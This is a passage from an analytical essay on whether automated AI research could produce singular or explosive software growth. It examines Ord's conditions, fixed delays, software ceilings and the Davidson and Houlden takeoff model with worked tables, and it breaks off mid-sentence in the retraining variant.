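Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if the rounds shrink fast enough. If round n takes 1/n units of time, the rounds shrink towards zero, but a thousand take about 7.5 units, a million take about 14, and the total grows without limit. If the first round takes half a unit and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds take one unit.

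Success on one condition can't make up for failure on the other. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes time 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity. In another, round n takes time 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, yet there is a singularity. Speed can rise only through larger gains per round or shorter rounds, and only shorter rounds can make it infinite in a finite time.

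The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a mechanism of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI supplies all the labour needed to double computing speed, and the AI runs on the faster computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Computing speed then becomes infinite after four years. This requires every part of the process, including building chip factories, to speed up with the computers.

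Forecasts usually report doubling times, which can hide how long each round of improvement takes. A one-second round that doubles software has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. If every round takes two seconds and the gain per round keeps growing, the doubling time shrinks towards zero without producing a singularity. In the earlier worked example, the first doubling took 11 days and the hundredth about nine hours. If each improvement had to wait for a new three-month training run, only three runs would fit into the 11 months before the supposed singularity.

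Three months is a realistic figure for training a large model. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, September 2026) lists training time of three months or more as one of the brakes on progress, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). The paper has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

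*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a conclusion close to Ord's with different mathematics. It keeps the Jones equation but makes today's research workforce depend on the software of some fixed time ago. With a three-month delay, the workforce during the first three months depends on software from before the start, so software can grow only by a finite amount. The same is true of every later three-month period. Any fixed delay, however short, therefore prevents software from reaching infinity in finite time. With a three-month delay and returns of 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, and the growth rate then takes about 21 months to rise tenfold. Without the delay, the same parameters give a tenfold rise in about 15 months and infinity in about 17.

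The proof applies when all AI labour passes through the delay. Li and colleagues say that it doesn't cover a system with an additional instant channel, and some loops in AI research are very short. An AI can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, whereas developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same, because they affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. This judgement is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it, and his argument depends heavily on how much improvement quick loops alone can produce.

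### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Once they reach a minimum, the shape of growth depends on what each round adds. A fixed amount per round gives a straight line, and a fixed percentage gives an exponential. He finds the fixed percentage quite plausible and builds a sequence of phases on it:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and software grows exponentially at a human pace.
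2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Software keeps growing exponentially, at a much higher machine pace.
4. Software approaches a ceiling, growth slows, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

A made-up example shows how a minimum round length changes the outcome. Suppose each round makes software twice as good, the first takes 12 months, and each later round is 10% shorter than the last. With no minimum, software becomes infinitely good after 120 months. Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The rounds reach that length after 24 doublings, at about 110 months, when software is about 17 million times better than at the start. It then doubles every month, so by month 120 it is about nine billion times better than at the start, rather than infinitely good.

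The order of the phases isn't guaranteed. With these numbers, a ceiling at a million times the starting level would stop progress after about 20 doublings, before rounds had reached their minimum length, so the phase of fast exponential growth would never happen. Ord also allows for other sequences, since the gain per round need not be a fixed percentage.

To get a plateau at all, he has to add something to the equation. In general form it becomes

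dA/dt = f(A) − g(A)

where g is a braking term that is close to zero at first and catches up with f at the ceiling. It could represent a lack of room for improvement as software nears perfection, or growing trouble with the size and complexity of the system, which could end progress well short of perfection. (Ord lists several other possible ceilings, from training data to physics.) A minimum generation time can't do the job of g. It limits the growth rate, so progress stops accelerating, but software keeps improving.

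Ord doesn't think any of this makes rapid automation safe. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it would with human researchers, with no change in the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year.

### What can measurements show?

Forecasters can't tell from the current returns to AI research whether growth will be singular without assuming the form of f. In Ord's general equation, the answer depends on whether the integral of 1/f(A) converges, which depends on f at every level up to infinity. Data cover only the levels that software has already reached.

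Extrapolating from measured returns can mislead in either direction, as two invented cases show. Suppose first that software, A, starts at 1 and improves at speed f(A) = e^(0.01·A). For the first 62 units of time, while A climbs to 100, a 1% rise in A raises the speed of progress by less than 1%. An analyst who fitted a power law to returns over that period would predict that the percentage growth rate will keep falling, but A becomes infinite 99 units after the start. Suppose instead that f(A) = A² until A reaches a million and f(A) = 1,000,000 × A from then on. Returns look explosive while A grows by six orders of magnitude, but growth is only exponential after that.

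Nobody has proposed either function as a description of AI research. Ord still treats a measured response above 1% as some evidence for singular growth, and one below 1% as some evidence against it. He would also look at whether the response has been rising or falling, and at how far and how fast generation times can be shortened. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report those times.

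Li and colleagues study an easier problem. They assume the power law is right and ask how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements arrive one at a time after random waits, and each multiplies software by a fixed factor. The average wait shortens as software improves. Labour is the only research input, so labour-only returns equal r.

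The threshold stays at r = 1 when randomness is added. If r is above 1, software becomes infinite at a finite date with probability 1, and if r is 1 or below, it never does. Randomness does turn the date into a range, whose width depends on the size of the improvements. Li and colleagues also prove that the relative uncertainty about the time remaining doesn't shrink as the date approaches, even for an observer who knows all the parameters.

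To study detection, they let an observer record the first n waits and then decide once. The observer knows the initial rate and knows exactly how much each improvement would speed up arrivals if progress were accelerating. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, the number of improvements needed is about

n ≈ 3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3)

when ℓ is small. Here ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement, so ℓ = 0.01 means that arrivals become about 1% more frequent each time. The evidence grows as ℓ²n³, because later waits differ more from what steady growth would give, and there are also more of them. If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs only four times as many improvements.

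The table applies this to an example with λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an initial growth rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. The date ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and times are in months.

| Size of each improvement | Range for the date of infinity | Improvements observed before deciding | Average time of decision | Average time then remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
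| 10% | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer can detect acceleration with about 60% of the expected time still ahead if progress consists of many small steps, but with only weeks or days left if it comes in a few large jumps. Real observers would do worse, because they see papers, experiments and model releases, and no one can say which of these counts as one improvement. They also don't know ℓ in advance. If ℓ could be any positive number, however small, no test on a fixed number of waits can guarantee anything useful. Li and colleagues present the dates as illustrations of their theorems, not as forecasts.

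Growth can also accelerate without becoming singular. Arrivals would speed up under A·log(A) or with a fixed delay too, so a test built to distinguish the power law from steady growth could give the same result in those cases. The test is useful for detecting that progress is speeding up, but it assumes that growth ends in a singularity.

Uncertainty about r affects the timing more than random arrivals do. If r might be only just above 1, singular growth could take extremely long to arrive. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a range of 0.73 to 2.09 for r, which matches one published estimate for image recognition. They get a 74% probability that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite because the probability of very long waits shrinks too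 slowly.

### Infinity as the point where the model breaks down

These equations can still be useful even though nothing real becomes infinite. In physics, an infinity in a model often marks the point where the model stops working and some unmodelled effect takes over. Ord suggests reading t*, the time at which the equations reach infinity, in the same way, as a date by which something else must have happened. If software starts far below its ceiling, the model could still fit many orders of magnitude of progress before that date.

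A model of this type can fail long before the singularity it predicts. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. That date is now about five weeks away, as Li and colleagues point out, and the population is still finite. Its growth rate began to fall in the late 1960s, within about a decade of the forecast and more than half a century before the predicted singularity. The curve's good fit to past data did not help predict when this slowdown would begin.

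Some infinities would also be harmless if they did occur, because they depend on the choice of measure. The average number of tasks a system completes between mistakes is 100 at 99% reliability, 1,000 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%, but nothing strange happens to the system at that point. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. It could go to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses, even if the system still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. Taking a measure's logarithm, however, can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of A becomes infinite on the same date as A.

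Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth, use the Jones equation in their supplement with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes growth reach infinity in finite time. Li and colleagues report that the supplement, too, treats the infinity as a sign that the equation no longer applies, not as a forecast. Chan and colleagues instead claim a finite speedup. If AI research becomes fully automated and returns stay near their historical level, progress could be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Dong Jing (2026), reporting on the paper for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, gives the range of historical estimates of those returns as about 1.2 to 1.9.

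The first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 2^(−0.39), or 0.76, times as long as the one before. After nine doublings, which take about 17 months, software is 512 times better than at the start, and the next doubling would take only 12 days. An endless series of doublings would take 19 months in total, so all improvement beyond 512 times would happen in the last 1.7 months.

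The tenfold claim therefore needs the power law to hold for less than three orders of magnitude. That isn't an unusually large range, since training efficiency in image recognition rose by about four orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2022. A reader can accept the claim and still dismiss the final seven weeks. But image recognition made those gains while computing power and the number of researchers both grew. The calculation also assumes that improvements feed back without delay, and its ninth doubling takes about 16 days, much less than the three months that the same authors give for training a large model.

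The value of λ is also questionable. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of research by 2.6, but duplicated work should keep λ below 1. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β. If λ were 0.6 and the ratio stayed at 1.386, β would be 0.43, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 35 months instead of 15 in the continuous version of the model.

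Chan and colleagues also expect physical limits to bring r below 1 eventually, as Li and colleagues report. That would end the acceleration and remove the singularity, but stopping progress altogether would also require a ceiling.

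## What could limit AI software, and how far away is the limit?

Software running on a fixed amount of hardware must have a performance limit. Davidson and Houlden give the extreme example that nobody will ever get a top expert's performance out of a basic calculator. The power law has no such limit, so a forecaster who wants to include one has to estimate it separately.

It is also hard to tell when AI software is close to its ceiling. A graph of AI progress may flatten because the software is near that ceiling, because scores are near the test's maximum, or because a shortage of something physical has stopped extra intelligence from being useful. People call all three "saturation".

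### Where could software stop improving?

Ord lists six ceilings that an intelligence explosion might run into.

| Ceiling | Why progress could stop there |
| --- | --- |
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments, can lose an unfair game and can't predict chaotic systems |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The best algorithms on the best hardware still have only one star's worth of energy until they expand beyond the solar system |
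| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power |
| Training data | The available data lack a lot of information, especially knowledge that people can't put into words |
| The starting AI | Weaknesses in the first system may stall the process early |

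The software ceiling in a forecast is whichever of these limits software reaches first. With hardware fixed, the ceiling can't be higher than the performance of the best possible program for existing chips, even if much better chips are possible. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that computation per unit of energy could still rise about 200-fold with the current type of chip, and about a millionfold if chips approach a physical limit on ordinary computing.

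Some of these ceilings could move. If neural networks were the constraint, AI researchers might find a different kind of algorithm that would raise the ceiling. Ord notes that people often assume an explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. An explosion that stopped earlier would produce a weaker AI, and explosions with different starting points might end at different levels.

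Training data could be one of the nearer limits. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, new internet data will no longer arrive fast enough to keep AI improving even at today's rate. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly worked around this limit by having models generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. The method may also suit AI research, where an AI can change some code and quickly measure the result. It suits biology less well, because feedback there can be slow, noisy and expensive. Software could therefore reach a data limit in one field while still improving in another, which a single number for the software level can't represent.

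### What can a test score show?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that AI research already shows diminishing returns. He reports that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. On those figures, a billion dollars bought about 0.3 points in 2021 and 0.014 points in 2025. He concludes that large inputs controlled by people, not self-sustaining improvement, drive AI progress.

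Gains on a test with a maximum score must eventually shrink, whatever happens to the returns to research. Once the best model scores above 83.9%, another 16.1-point gain is impossible. The table shows two imaginary systems that both start with half their answers correct. One halves its errors every year, and the other improves by ten percentage points every year.

| Year | Halving errors: correct answers | Halving errors: questions per mistake | Ten points a year: correct answers | Ten points a year: questions per mistake |
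| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 75% | 4 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 8 | 70% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 93.8% | 16 | 80% | 5 |
| 4 | 96.9% | 32 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 64 | 100% | infinite |

For the system that halves its errors each year, returns appear to diminish when measured by its score, because annual gains shrink from 25 points to less than two. Returns appear constant when the same progress is measured by the number of questions the system answers per mistake, which doubles every year and so grows exponentially at a steady rate.

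The system that gains ten points a year is an example of the converse case, the harmless infinity Ord describes. Its accuracy reaches 100% in year five, so its number of questions per mistake goes to infinity. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact.

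Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Neither scale is the correct one. Similarly, rescaling El Louadi's graph could make the slowdown disappear, but that wouldn't show that returns had held steady.

To measure software progress, a researcher has to hold computing power or performance fixed. MMLU comparisons that do this show rapid progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b. The later model scores substantially higher, which implies that training efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate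 that the price of running a model at least as good on MMLU as GPT-3.5 fell 500-fold in under three years. Some of that fall reflects cheaper hardware, but none of it would be visible in the top MMLU score.

El Louadi also expects the effort needed for each improvement to fall during an intelligence explosion. The Jones equation doesn't require that, since progress can accelerate while ideas get harder to find. Data showing that each improvement takes more effort than the last are therefore compatible with a later explosion, particularly when they come from years in which people still did most of the research.

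### Can more intelligence stop being useful?

Even if AI keeps improving, its value to the economy may level off. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. A car factory, for example, needs machines as well as software to control them. Better software can reduce waste and raise output, but only up to the machines' physical limits.

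They combine the two sectors with a formula that economists often use for labour and capital:

Y = [τ · P^ρ + (1−τ) · I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, P is the physical input, I is the intelligence input and τ is the weight on the physical sector. The exponent ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and output approaches a finite limit as I grows.

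Suppose τ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and P stays at 1. The formula then simplifies to Y = 2I/(I+1). Output is 1 when I is 1, about 1.82 when I is 10 and 1.998 when I is 1,000, and it never reaches 2. Doubling P would double that limit. If ρ were 0.5 instead, output would have no upper limit, and a millionfold increase in I would raise it about 250,000-fold.

The sign of ρ therefore determines whether there is saturation, and the evidence about that sign is indirect. Kording and Marinescu take their value of ρ from estimates of how easily manufacturers can substitute machines for workers. They also cite several findings that fit saturation. Cognitive ability is slightly lower among the highest earners than among those just below them. Information technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at its peak, despite enormous falls in the cost of computing. In a Danish study, workers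 who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time.

All of these findings have other possible explanations. Differences between well-paid people are tiny compared with the increases in intelligence in the model, earlier computers couldn't replace the people who used them, and the Danish result concerns early chatbots. As evidence in the other direction, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that researchers differ only modestly in brain size and education, yet in some fields exceptional ones can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers.

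Saturation of this kind wouldn't stop software from improving. Kording and Marinescu count better algorithms as part of the stock of AI capital, which can keep growing after output has levelled off. They also suggest that the returns to intelligence may diminish less when people use it to produce more intelligence, and cite as evidence that patents in computing and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s. AI research has its own scarce physical input, the computing power for experiments, but their evidence for saturation concerns the economy as a whole.

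### Where does the estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude come from?

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, measured in training efficiency, after AI fully automates AI research. They use human learning as an intermediate point in this estimate. In their forecast, they treat every value in that range as equally likely.

Davidson and Houlden assume that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so thirty years of human learning takes about 10^24 operations. They then suppose that training the first AI able to automate all AI research takes 10^28 operations, and that each operation the AI performs afterwards is as useful as one in an expert's brain. The AI would need 10,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the job, a gap of four orders of magnitude. To allow for uncertainty,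 they widen this to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

Human learning isn't the best possible either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it and guess the size of each.

| Improvement on human learning | Reason | Guessed gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More data | People don't live long enough to train their brains fully | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More relevant data | Experts spend only part of their lives studying their subject | 3 to 10 times |
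| Better data | AI could write and organise much better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Fewer physical constraints | Brain signals are slow, and connections adjust only to nearby activity | 3 to 100 times |
| The best of human variation | Designers could combine advantages now spread over many people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly and often misses the best solution | 3 to 30 times |
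| Better coordination | AIs could share internal states instead of using language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the lower guesses gives a gain of about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the upper guesses gives 90 trillion, or about 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden consider 14 extremely high and suspect that they have counted some gains twice, so they reduce the top of the range to 10. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders to this range of 4 to 10 gives the final range of 6 to 16.

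The largest guess, for the saving from more data, relies on Chinchilla scaling, a rule for training language models. Under this rule, training uses computing power most efficiently with about 20 pieces of text for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's roughly 10^14 connections as parameters and assume that a person takes in one piece of data a second, or 10^9 in 30 years. The most efficient amount under the rule would be two million times as much. If the rule applied to brains, a much smaller brain with far more experience could perform equally well after much less computation. They report that the researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated the saving at 4.5 orders of magnitude.

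### How reliable is the estimate?

Several of the seven gains could overlap. For example, better teaching material would probably also be more relevant, and a learning algorithm might be better because physical constraints have been removed. Davidson and Houlden account for this by lowering only the top of their range, but overlap would reduce the bottom too.

Their adjustment is also hard to judge because a total of 14 orders of magnitude was never likely, as it requires all seven gains to be at their maximum. If the gains were independent, and each were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, they would total about nine orders of magnitude on average, with a 90% chance of between 6.6 and 11.2. The range of 4 to 10 has a midpoint of seven, so the allowance for overlap lowers the middle of the estimate by about two orders of magnitude compared with this calculation.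 The size of that allowance is a matter of judgement.

The comparison with the brain adds further uncertainty. If the brain performed 10^17 operations a second instead of 10^15, the gap between AI and human learning would shrink from four orders of magnitude to two. At 10^13 it would grow to six. The gap also grows by one order of magnitude for every tenfold increase in the computation developers need to train the first fully automated AI researcher.

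Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different rule from Chinchilla scaling. If extra data gave only a tenfold gain, the low end of their guess, the upper total would fall from 14 to 10 before adjusting for overlap.

Past measured gains are much smaller than most of this range. Davidson and Houlden cite Epoch's finding that training efficiency for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, improved by two orders of magnitude in three years, and note that Epoch found no examples of much larger gains. The figure of four orders of magnitude for image recognition between 2012 and 2022 comes from the growth rate in a statistical model.

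Larger total gains are possible but hard to verify. Epoch AI's best guess is that software has recently improved tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, software would have improved roughly a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which would equal the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. The millionfold figure is suspect, according to the Epoch essay, because the two models' algorithms don't look that different. Better data may explain much of the gain.

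Growth in the size of training runs may explain some of the rest. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Part of the measured progress may therefore have come from using the same invention at a larger scale. That kind of progress would not continue on fixed hardware, so even an accurate measure of total past progress could be a poor guide to how much more is possible.

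Another problem with the GPT-2 comparison is that it measures how much less computation developers need for the same performance, whereas Davidson and Houlden intend their range to describe how much better an AI could become with the same training computation. They expect far less room for reductions at fixed performance, because nobody could train a generally capable AI with the computation that GPT-4 uses to process a single input. Small past reductions in computation therefore don't rule out large future improvements in performance.

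But much of their own range comes from comparisons at fixed performance. The gap to human learning is how much less computation a person needs to learn the same job, and the 4.5 orders of magnitude for extra data are also a saving in computation while matching the brain's performance. Treating these figures as room for better performance assumes that a saving in computation converts into an equal gain in performance, which may not be true over so many orders of magnitude.

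### Do other estimates agree?

Other published estimates provide little independent support. The Forethought note on physical limits estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 15. It assumes that training a then-hypothetical GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations, five orders of magnitude more than human learning, and then adds Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 4 to 10 orders.

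MacAskill and Moorhouse, also at Forethought, use human learning as a benchmark too. They estimate that current models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, and treat a further millionfold gain as possible. Chan and colleagues are uncertain how far away the physical and computational limits are.

The most sceptical figure is for how far a software intelligence explosion would go, rather than how far away the limit is. According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that an explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. It could end that early even if the limit were ten orders of magnitude away, for example because experiments ran short of computing power. According to the Epoch AI essay, computing power is likely to be a strong constraint, but there is still about a 15% chance of something like five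 orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. That forecast implies at least the same chance that software can improve that much.

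## What happens to takeoff forecasts when a limit on software is included?

Adding a ceiling on software to the equations stops a takeoff forecast from running to infinity. With some formulas, it also slows progress long before software gets near the ceiling. The fullest treatment is the model that Davidson and Houlden published with Forethought in August 2025, which supplied the parameter values for the earlier worked example.

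### The four inputs

The model takes four inputs and starts on the day an AI company deploys AI that can do all of its research. Davidson and Houlden define this as AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The model assumes that computing power then stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

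| Input | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Labour-only returns, αλ/β | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response to extra parallel labour, αλ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The value of 1.2 is the adjusted estimate that started from image recognition. The distance to the ceiling, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, is a guess. Each order of magnitude counts as one year because effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) has recently grown about tenfold a year.

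Davidson and Houlden compared several estimates of the initial speed-up. In a survey, five AI researchers expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growth in computing power, which stops in their scenario, so a fivefold overall speed-up requires a tenfold speed-up in software. Survey answers about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied a factor of 28.

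In the growth model, thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or about 2.8, and thirtyfold thinking speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5, because it involves no duplication. Together they give a speed-up of about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below most of the estimates, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier discoveries. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so a speed-up of 8 makes the first doubling take 0.375 months, or about 11 days.

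### How the ceiling enters

With constant parameters, each doubling of software takes 2^(β−αλ) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden rewrite this with p for αλ. If q stands for labour-only returns, then β = p/q, and the rule becomes

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/q − 1))

This is the same model in different symbols. The ceiling comes from a second rule, which lowers returns after every doubling:

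next q = current q − q₀/N

Here q₀ is the starting value of q, and N is the number of doublings between the start and the ceiling. Returns have halved after half of these doublings, and they reach zero at the ceiling. As q approaches zero, 1/q grows without limit, and so does the time the next doubling takes.

Since p stays fixed, a falling q is equivalent to a rising β (idea difficulty). At the median values, β starts at 0.25, reaches 0.30 a sixth of the way to the ceiling and 0.50 halfway there, and becomes infinite at the ceiling. The model therefore has the same form as the Jones equation, except that β is no longer constant.

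The value of N depends on the unit. Eleven orders of magnitude is about 36.5 doublings of training efficiency, but Davidson and Houlden measure software in parallel copies of the AI, which double faster. Four of these doublings make a year of software progress. Software accounts for only half of AI progress, so a year of AI progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings, and a ceiling 11 years away is 88 doublings away. The published results fit this reading, since some simulations reach ten years of progress, or 80 doublings. They could not do so if the ceilings were only 20 to 53 doublings away, as a direct conversion of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would imply.

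### A run at the median values

The table below compares this model with the constant-returns version. The figures come from applying the two rules to the median inputs, and Davidson and Houlden did not publish them.

| Doublings of software | Labour-only returns | Months elapsed | Length of the next doubling | Months elapsed if returns stay at 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 11.4 days | 0 |
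| 10 | 1.06 | 3.3 | 8.9 days | 3.2 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 4.7 | 8.6 days | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 6.1 | 8.9 days | 5.5 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 9.4 | 12 days | 7.1 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 15 | 27 days | 8.3 |
| 49 | 0.53 | 29 | 3.1 months | 9.0 |
| 60 | 0.38 | 163 | 3.8 years | 9.6 |

Over the first ten doublings, the version with constant returns and the version with a ceiling differ by only a few days. With a ceiling, returns fall just below 1 after 15 doublings, when the pace of progress peaks at about 33% above where it started. With constant returns, software reaches infinity at 11 months. By then, software in the version with a ceiling has doubled nearly 34 times, making it roughly 13 billion times as good as at the start.

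After 29 months, software is only a little over halfway to its ceiling, but a doubling already takes slightly longer than it did before AI took over the research. The remaining 39 doublings are possible in principle, but the 61st alone would take almost four years. Rapid progress ends in this run because returns fall on the way to the ceiling.

### Does the height of the ceiling matter most?

The next table shows the years of AI progress in the first year after full automation as each input varies in turn across its range and the others stay at their medians. The figures are again calculated from the two rules.

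| Input that varies | At its lower bound | At its median | At its upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Labour-only returns | 1.0 | 4.4 | 11 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Response to parallel labour | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

The ceiling's height has a modest effect at median returns, although Davidson and Houlden consider it their most uncertain input. Even a ceiling 22 orders of magnitude away, twice the median distance, would raise first-year progress only to 5.9 years' worth. The effect is much larger when returns are high. With returns at 3.6, software reaches the median ceiling within the first year, or nearly reaches the highest one. Total progress in that year is then about 6 years' worth with the lowest ceiling in the range and about 16 with the highest.

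The shape of the decline matters more at median returns. Davidson and Houlden caution that returns might hold up almost to the ceiling. If they stay at 1.2 for the first 80 of the 88 doublings, those 80 take 10.3 months, and progress is then 16 times as fast as at the start. That is ten years of AI progress in less than a year, compared with 4.4 years of progress under a steady decline with the same ceiling and starting returns. The difference is already large after 30 doublings, which take about 7 months with constant returns and more than 9 months with a steady decline. By then, the pace is 2.8 times its initial level with constant returns and slightly below its initial level with a steady decline.

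Returns could also run out early. Davidson and Houlden suggest that many orders of magnitude of improvement may require experiments too large for the available computing power. If returns fell steadily to zero over 36.5 doublings (the same figure the mistaken unit conversion would give), they would drop below 1 after about six doublings, and the pace would peak only 14% above its starting level. Software would double 20 times in about 8 months and about 23 times by month 11, but 30 doublings would take four years.

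Even a forecaster who knew the exact limit on software would still need to know how returns change as software approaches it, and the historical estimates are too imprecise to determine that.

### How likely is a very fast takeoff?

Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. They drew the distance to the ceiling evenly from its range. For the other three inputs, they gave each doubling within the range equal probability, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 was as likely as one between 16 and 32.

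They report the results as years of AI progress at the recent pace. Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between the model behind ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3. Because computing power contributes nothing, a run with three years of progress in one year needs six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings.

The last column of this table is a comparison that isn't in their paper. It uses the same ranges for the initial speed-up and the ceiling but removes the feedback loop, so software progresses at its initial pace until it hits the ceiling.

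| Outcome | Share of Davidson and Houlden's runs | Share with no feedback (arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years of progress within one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress within one year | 18% | 10% |
| At least 3 years of progress within four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress within four months | 12% | 0% |

The last column is calculated as follows. An initial speed-up of 6 gives three years of overall progress per year if the pace stays constant. There is a 60% chance that the speed-up is above 6. Ten years of progress in one year requires a speed-up of at least 20, which has a 17% chance, and a ceiling at least ten years away, which has a 60% chance. Multiplying these two probabilities gives 10%.

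The best-known result, a nearly 60% chance of three years of progress in one year, therefore provides little evidence of an accelerating feedback loop. The assumed initial speed-up is enough to produce that result. In the median run, the feedback loop adds less than half a year of progress in the first year, because 4.0 of the 4.4 years would have occurred at a steady pace. The feedback loop matters much more for extreme outcomes. It nearly doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months, and ten years of progress in four months would be impossible without it.

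Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress won't be 30 times as fast over a whole year unless a major new approach to AI appears. This follows almost directly from their choice of ceiling, because thirty years of progress needs 30 orders of magnitude of improvement and no run of the simulation allows more than 16. Someone who thinks the ceiling could be much higher has no reason to accept this conclusion based on the simulation.

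### Making time for retraining

Davidson and Houlden say that their initial speed-up already allows for the time it takes to train new models, but if progress accelerates, training runs have to become shorter too. They therefore ran a variant in which AI researchers use some of the improvements in software to shorten training instead of making the next model better. (In another variant, AI takes over the research gradually.)

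The retraining variant requires the length of a training run to halve each time the pace of software progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software, it now takes six, because one doubling goes towards faster training. In the update rule, the exponent x = p × (1/q − 1) becomes

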